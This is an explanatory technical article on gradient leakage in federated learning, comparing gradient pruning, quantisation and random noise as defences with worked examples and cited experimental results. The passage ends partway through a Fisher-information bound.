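# Gradient compression, random noise and differential privacy noise as defences against gradient leakage in federated learning

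## How model updates leak training data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold, without gathering the data in one place. The parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own examples and sends a central server only an update, which is either the gradient or the change in the model's weights after local training. The server combines the updates into an improved model and sends it back to the clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the name and the standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They were thinking of phones, which hold photos and typed messages (including passwords) that are useful for training but often too private to upload.

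The raw data stay where they are, but the update depends on them, and an attacker who sees the update can sometimes recover the training examples from it. This attack is called gradient leakage or gradient inversion. McMahan and colleagues already noted in a footnote that if a text model's input records only which words occur, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed.

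*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a shared model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy authority concluded that a gradient inversion attack might expose patients' information from the local model weights, and the project went no further. Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that the specific risks are assessed.

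### One round of training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A loss function measures how wrong the network's predictions are, and the gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training repeatedly moves the weights a small step against the gradient.

A round of federated averaging (FedAvg), the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, has four steps:

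1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them the current weights w.
2. Each chosen client splits its examples into batches of size B. For every batch b it takes the step w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; b), where ℓ is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. A full pass over the local data is an epoch, and the client makes E of them.
3. The client returns its new weights.
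4. The server averages the returned weights, counting each client in proportion to its number of examples, and the average becomes the model for the next round.

A client with 600 examples, batches of 10 and five epochs takes 300 steps before it sends anything. Doing this much work locally saves communication. FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than the ordinary method of sending a gradient after each step.

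FedSGD is the special case of federated averaging in which the client puts all its data in one batch and takes one step. Most published attacks assume FedSGD, but *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (Dimitrov, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) notes that real systems rarely use it because it requires too much communication. The server can subtract the weights it sent out from the weights that come back. *A Framework for Evaluating Gradient Leakage Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2020) points out that, after a single step, dividing this difference by the learning rate gives the gradient itself. After 300 steps, the same division gives the sum of 300 gradients, each taken at different weights.

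### The honest-but-curious server

The usual attacker in this research is the server. An honest-but-curious server follows the training protocol but tries to learn clients' data from what it receives. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) allows such a server to store and process each client's updates separately, but not to redesign the model to suit the attack or send out weights that differ from the true shared model.

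Such a server normally has the model, the update and the number of examples behind it. Attacks often assume that it has more information. *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024) ranks these extra assumptions by how easily a real server could meet them. General facts about images are easy to get, but it is harder to find out the client's data distribution, learning rate or batch size, or the internal statistics that some network layers compute on each batch.

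A malicious server, which tampers with the model, can do far more. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of an attack that inserts a specially built layer at the front of the network. The attack recovered at least 60 of 64 images at every batch size up to 64. Clients can detect such a change by inspecting the model. Wei and colleagues also consider an attacker who has compromised a client and reads the update before it leaves the device.

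### An exact leak from one neuron

In the simplest case the attack is a division. Take one neuron that receives four inputs, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products and a further number called the bias. Let the client's private example be

x = (0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0.3).

After the forward pass, training computes how fast the loss changes with the neuron's output. Call this the error, and let it be 0.5. Each weight affects the output in proportion to its own input, so by the chain rule the gradient for each weight is the error times that input. The bias enters the sum directly, so its gradient is the error alone:

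- weight gradient: 0.5 × (0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0.3) = (0.45, 0.05, 0.30, 0.15)
- bias gradient: 0.5

The client sends these five numbers. The server divides the first four by the fifth and gets (0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0.3), which is exactly x. The server doesn't have to guess or know what the data look like.

Phong and colleagues published this result for a single neuron in 2017. Geiping and colleagues extended it to networks of fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. They proved that the gradient uniquely determines a single input, as long as each layer has at least one neuron with a non-zero error.

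The division stops being exact when two examples reach the same neuron. Suppose the client averages the gradients of x and a second example, (0.2, 0.8, 0.4, 0.6), and the error is 0.5 for both. The server's division then returns their midpoint, (0.55, 0.45, 0.50, 0.45). Image networks also seldom begin with a fully connected layer, so division yields the signals entering a later layer rather than the pixels. An attacker can still use those signals. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an attack by a malicious server, starts from this division and then solves for the image that would have produced the recovered signals.

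### Gradient matching

For deep networks an honest-but-curious server can search for the input instead. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, introduced the method, known as gradient matching. The attacker starts with a dummy input x′ and a dummy label y′, both random, and runs them through the shared model to obtain a dummy gradient g′. Then the attacker compares g′ with the observed gradient g, changes x′ and y′ slightly so that the two move closer, and repeats. The model's weights stay fixed throughout. The quantity to minimise is the squared distance

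‖g′ − g‖², over x′ and y′.

The single-neuron example shows why this works. If the dummy input is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and, for simplicity, its error is fixed at 0.5, its weight gradient is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), at a squared distance of 0.0925 from the observed gradient. Raising the first and third entries of the dummy input and lowering the other two reduces this distance, which reaches zero only when the dummy input equals x.

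Zhu and colleagues recovered near-exact images from four datasets, including handwritten digits and faces. On a language model, they recovered most of the wording of three sentences in 30 iterations. But the image network was a favourable target because it had random, untrained weights, and they had replaced its activation functions with smooth ones because the search needs second derivatives. They reported that the attack worked only for batches of up to 8 images and resolutions of up to 64×64 pixels.

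The attack of Geiping and colleagues copes better with realistic networks. They argue that the length of a gradient mostly reflects how far training has progressed, while its direction carries the information about the example. So they compare directions, using the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, and add a term that favours natural-looking images:

1 − ⟨g′, g⟩ / (‖g′‖ ‖g‖) + α·TV(x′), over x′.

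TV, the total variation, sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises speckle. The coefficient α sets its weight. The label is no longer an unknown because the attacker can usually work it out beforehand from the last layer's gradient.

On a trained ResNet (a common family of image networks), the new attack roughly doubled the average similarity score between the reconstruction and the original, from 6.9 to 13.95 decibels. On the small untrained network from the earlier work, the older attack still scored much higher, at 46 decibels against 18. The new attack's most important change was to the optimiser, the routine that decides how to adjust the dummy input at each step. In a separate test on a trained network, going back to the old optimiser lowered the score by 15 decibels, going back to the squared distance lowered it by 5, and removing the image term lowered it by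 less than 0.2. According to Valadi and colleagues, the basic objective has hardly changed since 2019, and newer attacks differ mainly in what the attacker is allowed to know or do.

### Larger batches and more local steps

A larger batch gives the attacker more unknowns to solve for from an update of the same size. Du and colleagues prove that once the batch contains more numbers than the model has parameters, at least one false batch produces the same gradient as the true one, so even a perfect match does not show that the attacker has recovered the true batch. In practice the search fails long before that point. Guo and colleagues derive an upper bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the batch size. The proof assumes a smooth, bowl-shaped matching objective, which deep networks do not have, so the bound is better treated as a trend than as a prediction, and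 their experiments follow that trend. They also found that images with the same label are especially hard to separate. In batches of four, the similarity score fell from 22 decibels when no images shared a label to 14 when all four did.

Averaging gradients over a batch protects some images more than others. Geiping and colleagues attacked the averaged gradient of 100 images. Most of the reconstructions were unrecognisable, but a few clearly showed their subject.

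Dimitrov and colleagues give three reasons why a FedAvg update, which combines several local training steps, is harder to invert than a single gradient. The client computes most of its gradients at intermediate weights that the server never receives, the server has no record of which examples went into which batch, and labels are harder to infer because the weights change while the labels vary from batch to batch. Du and colleagues measured the effect of local steps on batches of four small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard test set. Their reconstruction error rose from 0.019 after one local step to 0.12 after two and 0.25 after eight, on a perceptual scale where they treat anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable.

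But Dimitrov and colleagues built an attack for this setting. It simulates the client's whole training run on dummy images and uses the fact that the same images return in every epoch. On handwritten characters, it recovered more than 45% of a client's images from updates computed over 10 epochs of 10 batches, while an earlier method recovered less than 10%. Handwritten characters are easier targets than photographs, and the simulation requires the client's training settings. Guo and colleagues tested the effect of knowing those settings on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. With five epochs and batches of 16, the perceptual error was 0.11 for an attacker who knew the settings and 0.33 for one who treated the update as a plain gradient. Many local steps therefore make the attack harder and more dependent on knowing the client's settings, but they don't rule it out.

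Other features of the target also affect whether an attack works. Du and colleagues found that attacks worked only early in training, although Geiping and colleagues had recovered recognisable photographs from a fully trained network. The strongest recent evidence for doubting these attacks comes from Valadi and colleagues, who attacked modern image models at full resolution with one image per batch and known labels. They recovered coarse shapes and colours from one model, and only faint colour or noise from the rest. They conclude that this kind of reconstruction is improbable on such models, but they exclude attackers who have an image generator or other learned knowledge of the client's data. They cite earlier work in which such an attack reconstructed full-size images.

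Gradient leakage attacks have a growing range of targets, which *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists as including large batches, leakage that builds up over several rounds, and language models. According to *SPEAR++* (2025), it is still poorly understood when these attacks are a realistic threat. An attack's failure is therefore weak evidence by itself that a defence works, since the attack might have failed without the defence.

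### Measuring leakage and utility

Researchers score an attack by comparing the reconstruction with the true example. Five measures recur.

| Measure | What it computes | A more successful attack gives |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error (MSE) | Average squared difference between matching pixels | A lower value; 0 is an exact copy |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) | The MSE on a logarithmic scale, in decibels | A higher value |
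| Structural similarity (SSIM) | Agreement in local brightness, contrast and structure | A higher value; 1 is an exact copy |
| Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) | Distance between the features that a trained network extracts from the two images | A lower value; 0 is an exact copy |
| Attack success rate | Share of training examples that the attacker reconstructs to a set standard | A higher value |

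A defence should move each of them in the opposite direction. For pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR equals −10 log₁₀(MSE). The exact recovery of x above has an MSE of 0, while the blend of two examples has an MSE of about 0.069, or a PSNR of 11.6 decibels. LPIPS, the perceptual scale in the results of Du and colleagues and of Guo and colleagues, has "similarity" in its name, but a high value means that the images are unlike.

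These measures can disagree with each other and with human judgement. In the experiments of Geiping and colleagues, reconstructions from a trained ResNet looked better than those from an untrained one but scored lower on PSNR. Valadi and colleagues obtained images with recognisable content at an SSIM of 0.054 on one network, but only traces of colour at 0.343 on another network with larger images. Because SSIM also rewards a match in overall colour, they judged success by eye as well. *Enhancing Privacy against Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022) calls MSE inadequate for detecting a leak because reconstructions are so noisy. *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2022) shows that a reconstruction can reveal what a picture contains without matching it pixel by pixel, a leak that PSNR and SSIM may miss.

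A convincing picture from an attack does not prove that the update leaked it. Guo and colleagues tested an attack that relies on a pretrained image generator by giving it random noise instead of the true gradient. The attack still produced plausible pictures of the right class, because it had the label.

*Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) counts an attack as successful when the reconstruction loss falls below a chosen threshold. Studies with different thresholds can report different attack success rates for the same images, so it is safest to compare rates within one study.

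Utility is simpler to measure than privacy. The usual measure is test accuracy, the share of examples outside the training set that the finished model classifies correctly. A defence's effect on utility is the gap between this accuracy and that of the same model trained without the defence. Some defences reach nearly the same accuracy but need more training rounds. Studies of compression also measure how much data each client sends.

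### Three ways to alter an update

Yue and colleagues write a defence as a function φ that the client applies to its update g, so that the server receives φ(g). Gradient compression sets some entries of the update to zero, often the smallest ones, or stores every entry at lower precision. Random noise adds to each entry an independent random number of a chosen typical size σ. Zhu and colleagues tried both in the paper that introduced gradient matching. Differential privacy noise first scales down any gradient or update whose norm (its overall length) exceeds a clipping bound C. It then adds noise whose size σ is a set multiple of C, chosen so that a stated mathematical guarantee of privacy holds.

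## The case for gradient compression

Engineers developed gradient compression to save bandwidth, not to protect privacy. Sending a full gradient after every step is slow, especially from a phone. *Deep Gradient Compression* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2017) shrank the gradient of one image network from 97 megabytes to 0.35 without losing accuracy. If clients can leave out 99.9% of the gradient and still train a good model, the omission might also defend against gradient leakage by depriving an attacker of necessary information.

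### Pruning and quantisation

Magnitude pruning keeps the entries of an update with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. The client then sends only the remaining values and their positions. Many papers call this method top-k, where k is the number of entries kept. Random pruning drops entries at random.

In the single-neuron example, the client sent four weight gradients (0.45, 0.05, 0.30, 0.15) and a bias gradient of 0.5. Magnitude pruning at a ratio of 40% removes the two smallest of these five numbers, so the server receives

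(0.45, 0, 0.30, 0) and 0.5.

Division now gives (0.9, 0, 0.6, 0). The two largest inputs are still exact, and the server also learns that the other two were no larger than 0.6. The reconstruction scores 16 decibels, compared with 11.6 after averaging with a second example, so pruning protects the client less in this case.

When all inputs lie between 0 and 1, magnitude pruning removes a neuron's bias gradient last, because each weight gradient is the bias gradient multiplied by an input and so cannot exceed it in magnitude. Random pruning at the same ratio would remove the bias gradient 40% of the time, and the server would then know only the ratios between the surviving inputs. In a real network, the pruning threshold applies to a whole layer or a whole update, so some neurons lose all their gradient entries while others lose almost none.

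Magnitude pruning stays closer to the original update than random pruning does. The two entries dropped above hold only 4% of the update's squared length, whereas random pruning would lose 40% on average. Random pruning can compensate by scaling up the entries it keeps, so that the result equals the original update on average. *Intrinisic Gradient Compression for Federated Learning* (Melas-Kyriazi and Wang, 2021) explains that such unbiased methods are easier to analyse, but biased ones, including magnitude pruning, often work well in practice.

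Quantisation stores each entry in fewer than the usual 32 bits. Half precision uses 16, an 8-bit integer allows 256 values, and sign-only compression sends one bit for the sign. If the client in the example rounds to 8-bit integers, with 127 steps between zero and the largest entry, the server recovers (0.898, 0.102, 0.598, 0.299), which is almost exact. Signs alone would reveal only that all four inputs were positive.

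### Error feedback

Small gradients add up if they keep pointing the same way, so a client that discards them at every step can pull the model off course. Error feedback corrects this: the client stores what it did not send and adds it to its next update. Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, write one step as

p = ηg + e; send C(p); then set e = p − C(p),

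where g is the gradient, η the learning rate, C the compression and e the stored error, which starts at zero. In the example, leaving η aside, the client stores the 0.05 and the 0.15 that it pruned. If the same gradient comes up again, the 0.15 grows to 0.30 and then to 0.45, and by the third round at the latest it is large enough to send.

A small counterexample in the same paper shows what can happen without error feedback. A model has one weight, whose gradient is 4 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. The average gradient is +0.25, so ordinary training lowers the weight, as it should. But the sign is negative three times out of four, so training on signs alone pushes the weight up. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that error feedback removes this problem for any compressor that satisfies

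‖C(p) − p‖² ≤ (1 − δ)‖p‖²

for some fixed δ above zero, which means that it always preserves at least a minimum share of what it compresses. For smooth losses, training then converges at the same rate as without compression, although heavier compression takes longer to catch up.

Their experiments agree with the theory. On CIFAR-100 with batches of 8, sign-only compression lowered accuracy by 36 percentage points from the 74.9% reached by uncompressed training. Adding error feedback reduced the loss to 0.6 points. With batches of 128, the loss was 2.2 points without error feedback and 0.9 with it. These tests used a single worker, so they don't show how well error feedback works with many clients.

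At very high pruning ratios, storing the unsent entries doesn't fully preserve accuracy. At 99.9%, Lin and colleagues found that most weights went 600 to 1,000 steps between updates, and by then the stored gradients were out of date. In their four-processor test on CIFAR-10, an earlier method that stored unsent entries reached 92.75% accuracy, compared with 93.75% without compression. They reached 93.87% with four additions. Two correct the momentum, a running average of past gradients that speeds up training. The third clips each gradient before storing it, and the fourth is a warm-up period that raises the pruning ratio from 75% to 99.9% over the first four of 164 epochs.

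### Why compression might protect the data

Gradient compression is appealing largely because many systems would compress their updates anyway, so the defence adds little overhead. Magnitude pruning also seems well suited to the task because it keeps the entries that change the model most and drops the many small ones, which an attacker would have used to help reconstruct the training data.

Each entry of a gradient gives the attacker one equation in the unknown pixels, and pruning removes equations. The image network that Melas-Kyriazi and Wang trained on CIFAR-10 has 6,570,880 weights, while each photograph has 3,072 pixel values. Pruning 20% of the entries leaves more than five million equations. Pruning 99.9% leaves about 6,570, enough in principle to determine two photographs but not three. The count is only a rough guide, since the equations are non-linear and many overlap, but it suggests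 that mild pruning doesn't protect the data by making it impossible to determine. Zhu and colleagues instead argue that pruning corrupts the gradient the attacker tries to match. The attacker treats the zeros as real values and searches for an image that would produce them. This protection is weaker against an attacker who adapts, for example by comparing only the entries that arrive.

Error feedback complicates the privacy argument because the client sends the missing entries later instead of withholding them for good. According to *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees* (2020), client-side error feedback may increase privacy leakage when combined with a differentially private form of sign compression, but the paper leaves the extra leakage to future work. Error feedback can also make inversion harder, because an entry stored for hundreds of steps reaches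 the server as a sum over hundreds of batches. Lin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to training that entry with a larger batch, and larger batches are generally harder to invert. But the warm-up period in Lin and colleagues' method prunes least in the first epochs, which is when Du and colleagues found attacks most effective.

### The first defence experiments

Zhu and colleagues tested compression and noise against their own gradient-matching attack. They judged by eye whether the reconstructions were recognisable, and measured accuracy on CIFAR-100.

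| Defence | Accuracy | Stopped the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | No |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.0001 | 75.6% | No |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.001 | 73.3% | No |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.01 | 45.3% | Yes |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.1 | 1% or less | Yes |
| Half precision (16-bit) | 76.1% | No |
| 8-bit integers | 53.7% | Yes |
| Magnitude pruning above about 20% | Not reported | Yes |

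Laplace noise, which produces extreme values more often than Gaussian noise, gave almost the same results. A second 16-bit format also failed to stop the attack. The pruning ratios tested ranged from 1% to 70%. Ratios up to 10% had almost no effect, 20% left obvious flaws in the reconstructions, and higher ratios made them unrecognisable.

In this table, every noise and quantisation setting that stopped the attack reduced accuracy by more than 20 points. Pruning compares well only because the table omits its accuracy. For that, Zhu and colleagues relied on earlier work, including that of Lin and colleagues, in which error feedback allowed compression by a factor of more than 300 without loss of accuracy. Such compression requires pruning over 99% of the entries, far above the 20% that seemed to defeat the attack, so Zhu and colleagues called compression a practical defence and pruning the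 most effective one that leaves the training setup unchanged. But the leakage experiment used a network with random weights, whereas the accuracy results came from distributed training with error feedback and several further corrections. Zhu and colleagues also conclude, less favourably for pruning, that defences prevent the leak only once they begin to reduce accuracy.

The 22.6-point loss with 8-bit gradients needs similar care, because Karimireddy and colleagues used one bit per entry on the same dataset and lost less than a point. The networks differed, but much of the loss probably came from how Zhu and colleagues quantised the gradients rather than from low precision itself. The example also shows that 8-bit rounding can leave an exact leak almost intact, so it isn't a general defence just because it stops one search-based attack.

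### Can a model learn from pruned gradients?

In *PRECODE*, Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland (2021) measured what the earlier table had left out. They proposed a defence that adds a layer of randomness inside the network, and used pruning and noise as baselines. They trained two small networks on CIFAR-10, one with four fully connected hidden layers and the other LeNet, a simple convolutional network. They then attacked 128 training images with the method of Geiping and colleagues, and counted an image as recovered if its SSIM was at least 0.6.

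| Defence | Fully connected: accuracy | Fully connected: images recovered | LeNet: accuracy | LeNet: images recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.92% | 100% | 61.19% | 42.45% |
| Noise, σ = 0.001 | 51.36% | 63.80% | 62.13% | 30.47% |
| Noise, σ = 0.01 | 42.55% | 0% | 54.36% | 0% |
| Pruning the smallest 10% | 10.04% | 3.12% | 23.40% | 0% |

With ten classes, 10.04% accuracy is no better than guessing. Scheliga and colleagues tried milder pruning, still couldn't train an accurate model, and left pruning out of their remaining experiments. Taken at face value, these results refute the claim that pruning reduces accuracy only slightly.

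The most obvious explanation is that Scheliga and colleagues did not use error feedback, since they do not mention it. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) provide some support for this in *Revisiting Gradient Pruning*, where they developed a form of pruning that removes some of the largest gradient entries as well as the smallest. With error feedback, its accuracy was close to that of undefended training, but without it the models did badly and sometimes failed to converge. Larger networks were less affected, which Xue, Hu and colleagues attribute to spare weights that hardly affect the result.

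But missing error feedback is probably not the whole explanation. Xue and colleagues were pruning 80% of the entries, including the most important ones. The smallest 10% hold at most a tenth of the gradient's squared length, and usually much less, so removing them should barely affect ordinary gradient descent. Scheliga and colleagues' optimiser, Adam, may have made things worse, because it divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so small entries change the weights nearly as much as large ones. With their settings, an entry that survives after a long run of zeros causes a step about three times the learning rate, which could make training unstable.

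The privacy results are just as surprising, because pruning 10% cut the share of recovered images from 100% to 3% on the fully connected network, whereas Zhu and colleagues saw almost no effect at that ratio. Both the accuracy and the leakage look like the results of much heavier pruning. The experiment is a good reason to measure accuracy and privacy in the same training run, but it is weak evidence of how much mild pruning normally reduces accuracy.

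Error feedback works only if clients take part repeatedly, because a phone that the server picks for only one round never sends what it stored. Melas-Kyriazi and Wang simulated conditions close to this. They divided CIFAR-10 among 10,000 clients, each with five images of a single class, and found that magnitude pruning performed poorly even when it compressed the updates only threefold. They also trained a language model with 124 million weights on conversations held by 17,568 clients, passing over the data twice. Sending only the 500,000 largest entries raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 13.9 to 17.1. Lin and colleagues compressed gradients with almost no loss of accuracy, but on machines that took part in every step, so their result may carry over better to a few hospitals that train together every day than to millions of phones.

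Instead of pruning, Melas-Kyriazi and Wang have clients multiply the gradient by a random matrix that the server also knows, which turns millions of entries into a much shorter list. On the language model, this reached a perplexity of 14.8 with about thirtyfold compression. They also tried to reconstruct one photograph of a dog from the gradient of a network with 60 million weights, after compressing that gradient to 65,536 numbers. The reconstruction was much worse than from the full gradient, but the dog's outline was still visible. A standard input for such a network has 150,528 pixel values, more than twice the number of values the attacker received, so the image partly leaked even though the attacker had fewer equations than unknowns. They conclude that removing the problem entirely would take a method such as differential privacy.

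### Heavier compression under attack

The pruning ratios with the best record in training are far above 20%, so the defence also needs testing at those ratios. *Trustworthiness of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Distributed Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied the attack of Geiping and colleagues to a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, under heavy compression by magnitude pruning and by the method from *PowerSGD* (2019). The PowerSGD method treats a layer's gradient as a table of numbers and approximates it by the product of two much thinner tables, with error feedback for the remainder. The width of the thin tables is called the rank, and a lower rank means heavier compression.

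A large layer of ResNet-18 has 512 × 4,608 weights. The two thin tables hold about 11% as many numbers at rank 50 and about 0.2% at rank 1. Li and colleagues matched the pruning to these compression rates, so they would have pruned roughly 89% to 99.8% of the gradient in such a layer.

Low-rank compression and pruning both made the reconstructions much worse. On CIFAR-10, the mildest setting reduced the average SSIM from 0.345 without compression to 0.134 with the low-rank method and 0.026 with pruning. On MNIST, a set of simple handwritten digits, it fell from 0.869 to 0.613 with the low-rank method and 0.172 with pruning. The low-rank method at rank 50 therefore left much of a digit's structure in place, while pruning at a similar compression rate removed most of it. At the heaviest setting, pruning reduced the score to below 0.01 on all three datasets tested.

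These numbers come from ten images per setting, and the attack was not especially strong even without a defence, as its score on CIFAR-10 varied widely between images. Li and colleagues also argue that compression stops the attack from converging, because no image can match a compressed gradient perfectly. They are right that a perfect match is impossible, but an attacker only needs a recognisable picture.

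Li and colleagues also tested membership inference, which tries to tell whether a particular example was in the training set. Compression made little difference on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, where the attacks did only slightly better than guessing. On CIFAR-100, the heaviest pruning reduced the attacks' success rate from 67–73% to 52–56%. They conclude that membership inference may be a poor measure of privacy here. Alternatively, compression may hide what an image looks like without hiding that the client used it. The drop on CIFAR-100 could also mean that the heavily pruned model had learned less from its training data, but the study reports no accuracy figures that would settle this.

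### Pruning the largest entries as well

Xue and colleagues measured accuracy and leakage together, and their results cast doubt on the 20% threshold. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten clients whose data followed the same distribution, and used error feedback with both forms of pruning. The attacks included Geiping and colleagues' attack and one in which a malicious server added a special layer to the model.

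| Defence | Accuracy | SSIM, attack of Geiping and colleagues | SSIM, malicious server |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.62% | 0.954 | 0.933 |
| Magnitude pruning, 80% | 93.44% | 0.769 | 0.038 |
| Dual pruning, 80% | 93.40% | 0.287 | 0.051 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.01 | 76.01% | 0.333 | 0.899 |

Magnitude pruning at 80% reduced accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, which supports the claim that pruning has little effect on accuracy when combined with error feedback. It also stopped the malicious server's attack, which noise did not, because pruning breaks the pattern of gradient entries that the added layer depends on. But an honest-but-curious server could still reconstruct recognisable images at 80% pruning, four times the ratio that Zhu and colleagues had thought sufficient.

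Xue and colleagues argue that magnitude pruning is a weak defence for the same reason that it is good for training. It keeps the largest entries, so the pruned gradient stays close to the true one, and they argue that the reconstruction error grows with the distance between the two. This argument rests on an approximate derivation that they describe as non-rigorous. In the five-number example, pruning 40% of the entries moves the update by only 21% of its length. Large entries also reveal the label. In the last layer of a classifier, the error for the correct class is as large as the errors for all the other classes combined, so its entries stand out and survive pruning.

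Their remedy, dual gradient pruning, removes the largest 5% of the entries in each layer along with the smallest 75%. In the example, removing the largest and smallest numbers leaves (0.45, 0, 0.30, 0.15) and no bias gradient to divide by. The server can still work out that the three surviving inputs are in the ratio 3:2:1. In the experiments, dual pruning reduced the SSIM of the honest-but-curious attack from 0.769 to 0.287 with almost no further loss of accuracy. The whole scheme cut communication per epoch from 85 to 52 megabytes. The saving is modest because clients keep different entries, so the combined update they download is no longer sparse.

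Plain magnitude pruning can reach privacy similar to that of dual pruning if its pruning ratio is higher. Xue and colleagues compared magnitude pruning at 95% with dual pruning at 80% on CIFAR-100. On ResNet-18, accuracy was 73.68% with magnitude pruning and 74.04% with dual pruning, too small a difference to matter much. On LeNet, it was 26.75% and 32.42%. A large network trained by a few regular clients can therefore tolerate heavy pruning with either method, while a small one loses noticeably more accuracy with magnitude pruning.

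## The case for random noise

A client that prunes its update still sends the surviving entries exactly as it computed them, which is why 40% pruning in the single-neuron example left the two largest inputs exact. Random noise changes every entry instead. The client adds an independent random number to each one, so the server receives

φ(g) = g + n,

where every entry of n has mean zero and standard deviation σ. The noise can be Gaussian, following the familiar bell curve, or Laplace. The client neither clips the update nor tracks a privacy budget, so σ has to come from experiment: a researcher attacks the model at increasing noise levels until the reconstructions fail, then checks how accurate the model still is.

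### Noise in the single-neuron example

The client's update was (0.45, 0.05, 0.30, 0.15) for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. Suppose it adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 and happens to draw (0.08, −0.12, 0.05, −0.03) and −0.06. The server receives

(0.53, −0.07, 0.35, 0.12) and 0.44.

Division now gives (1.20, −0.16, 0.80, 0.27), whereas the true input is (0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0.3).

Noise enters this calculation twice, through the weight gradient and through the bias gradient that the server divides by. To first order, the error on an input x has a standard deviation of

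(σ / 0.5) × √(1 + x²) = 0.2 × √(1 + x²),

which runs from 0.20 for the smallest of the four inputs to 0.27 for the largest. The mean squared error averages about 0.053, or 12.8 decibels, compared with 16 decibels after 40% pruning. The comparison slightly flatters noise, which here moves the update by about 30% of its length, while pruning moved it by 21%.

An attacker who knows that every input lies between 0 and 1 can remove some of the error that noise adds, by lowering 1.20 to 1 and raising −0.16 to 0. In this draw, that reduces the mean squared error from 0.050 to 0.015. Estimates of how well noise protects the data must therefore account for what the attacker already knows.

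### Simple to add, and right on average

Adding random noise takes one random draw per weight and works on any network. The client can add it to the finished update, without computing a separate gradient for each example, which the usual form of example-level differential privacy requires. The client can also set the noise level σ to any value, whereas quantisation allows only fixed steps, such as from 16 bits to 8. Unlike compression, noise doesn't save bandwidth, because a noisy update has no zeros to leave out.

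Noise is also unbiased, like random pruning with rescaled entries. In *Optimal Defenses Against Gradient Reconstruction Attacks*, Chen, Gürsoy and Lei (2024) measure utility by how much one training step lowers a linear approximation of the loss. By this measure, noise makes the improvement vary but doesn't change its expected value. In the example, the standard deviation is 13% of the expected improvement, whereas pruning 40% of the entries reduces the improvement by 4% every time.

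Averaging over clients helps too. If 100 clients add independent noise of equal size, the noise in their average is a tenth as large, but an attacker who inspects one client's update still faces all the noise that client added.

However, the straight-line approximation leaves out the main drawback of noise. Because the loss surface curves, random movement in thousands or millions of directions tends to increase the loss. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* proves that, for smooth, bowl-shaped losses and a fixed learning rate, the expected loss ends up within a certain distance of its minimum, and that this distance grows in proportion to the learning rate and the noise variance. True gradients shrink as training nears the minimum but the noise does not, so the noise eventually dominates each step. A lower learning rate reduces this distance but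 slows training.

### Why noise limits every attacker

An input always produces the same update if no noise is added, so an attacker with enough computing power may be able to work backwards from the update to the input. Adding random noise means that many inputs could have produced the update that arrived.

Suppose the server has narrowed the client's example down to two equally likely candidates, the true x and (0.8, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4), both with an error of 0.5. Their exact updates differ by 0.05 in each weight gradient, a total distance of 0.1. When σ is also 0.1, even the best possible method of telling them apart is right only 69% of the time, regardless of computing power. With 40% magnitude pruning instead of noise, the two candidates produce (0.45, 0, 0.30, 0) and (0.40, 0, 0.25, 0), which the server can distinguish with certainty.

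Fisher information extends this comparison from two candidates to a continuous range. It measures how sharply the probability of the received update changes when the input changes slightly. For an input x and a received update y, it is the matrix

J_F(x) = E[ ∇ₓ log p(y | x) · ∇ₓ log p(y | x)ᵀ ],

where p(y | x) is the probability density of receiving y when the true input is x. With Gaussian noise and a single unknown, this reduces to the square of the gradient's slope divided by σ. In the example, a weight gradient changes by 0.5 for each unit of input, so the Fisher information about each input is (0.5 / 0.1)² = 25, provided that the server knows the neuron's error.

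The Cramér–Rao bound states that the variance of an estimate cannot be less than one divided by the Fisher information. Here that minimum is 1/25 = 0.04, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.2. The division attack is slightly less accurate because it must also estimate the neuron's error from a noisy number.

In its basic form, the bound covers only unbiased attackers, whose reconstructions are right on average. Real attackers are usually biased, since they prefer natural-looking images. *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (2023) gets round this with the van Trees inequality, a version of the bound that includes the attacker's prior knowledge and holds for any attacker. Chen and colleagues use the same inequality for gradients. For any reconstruction method R, they show that

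E‖R(y) − x‖² ≥ n² / ( E[tr J_F(x)] + n · λ(J_P) ).

- The left side is the expected squared error, averaged over the data and the noise.
- n is the number of values in the input, such as pixels.
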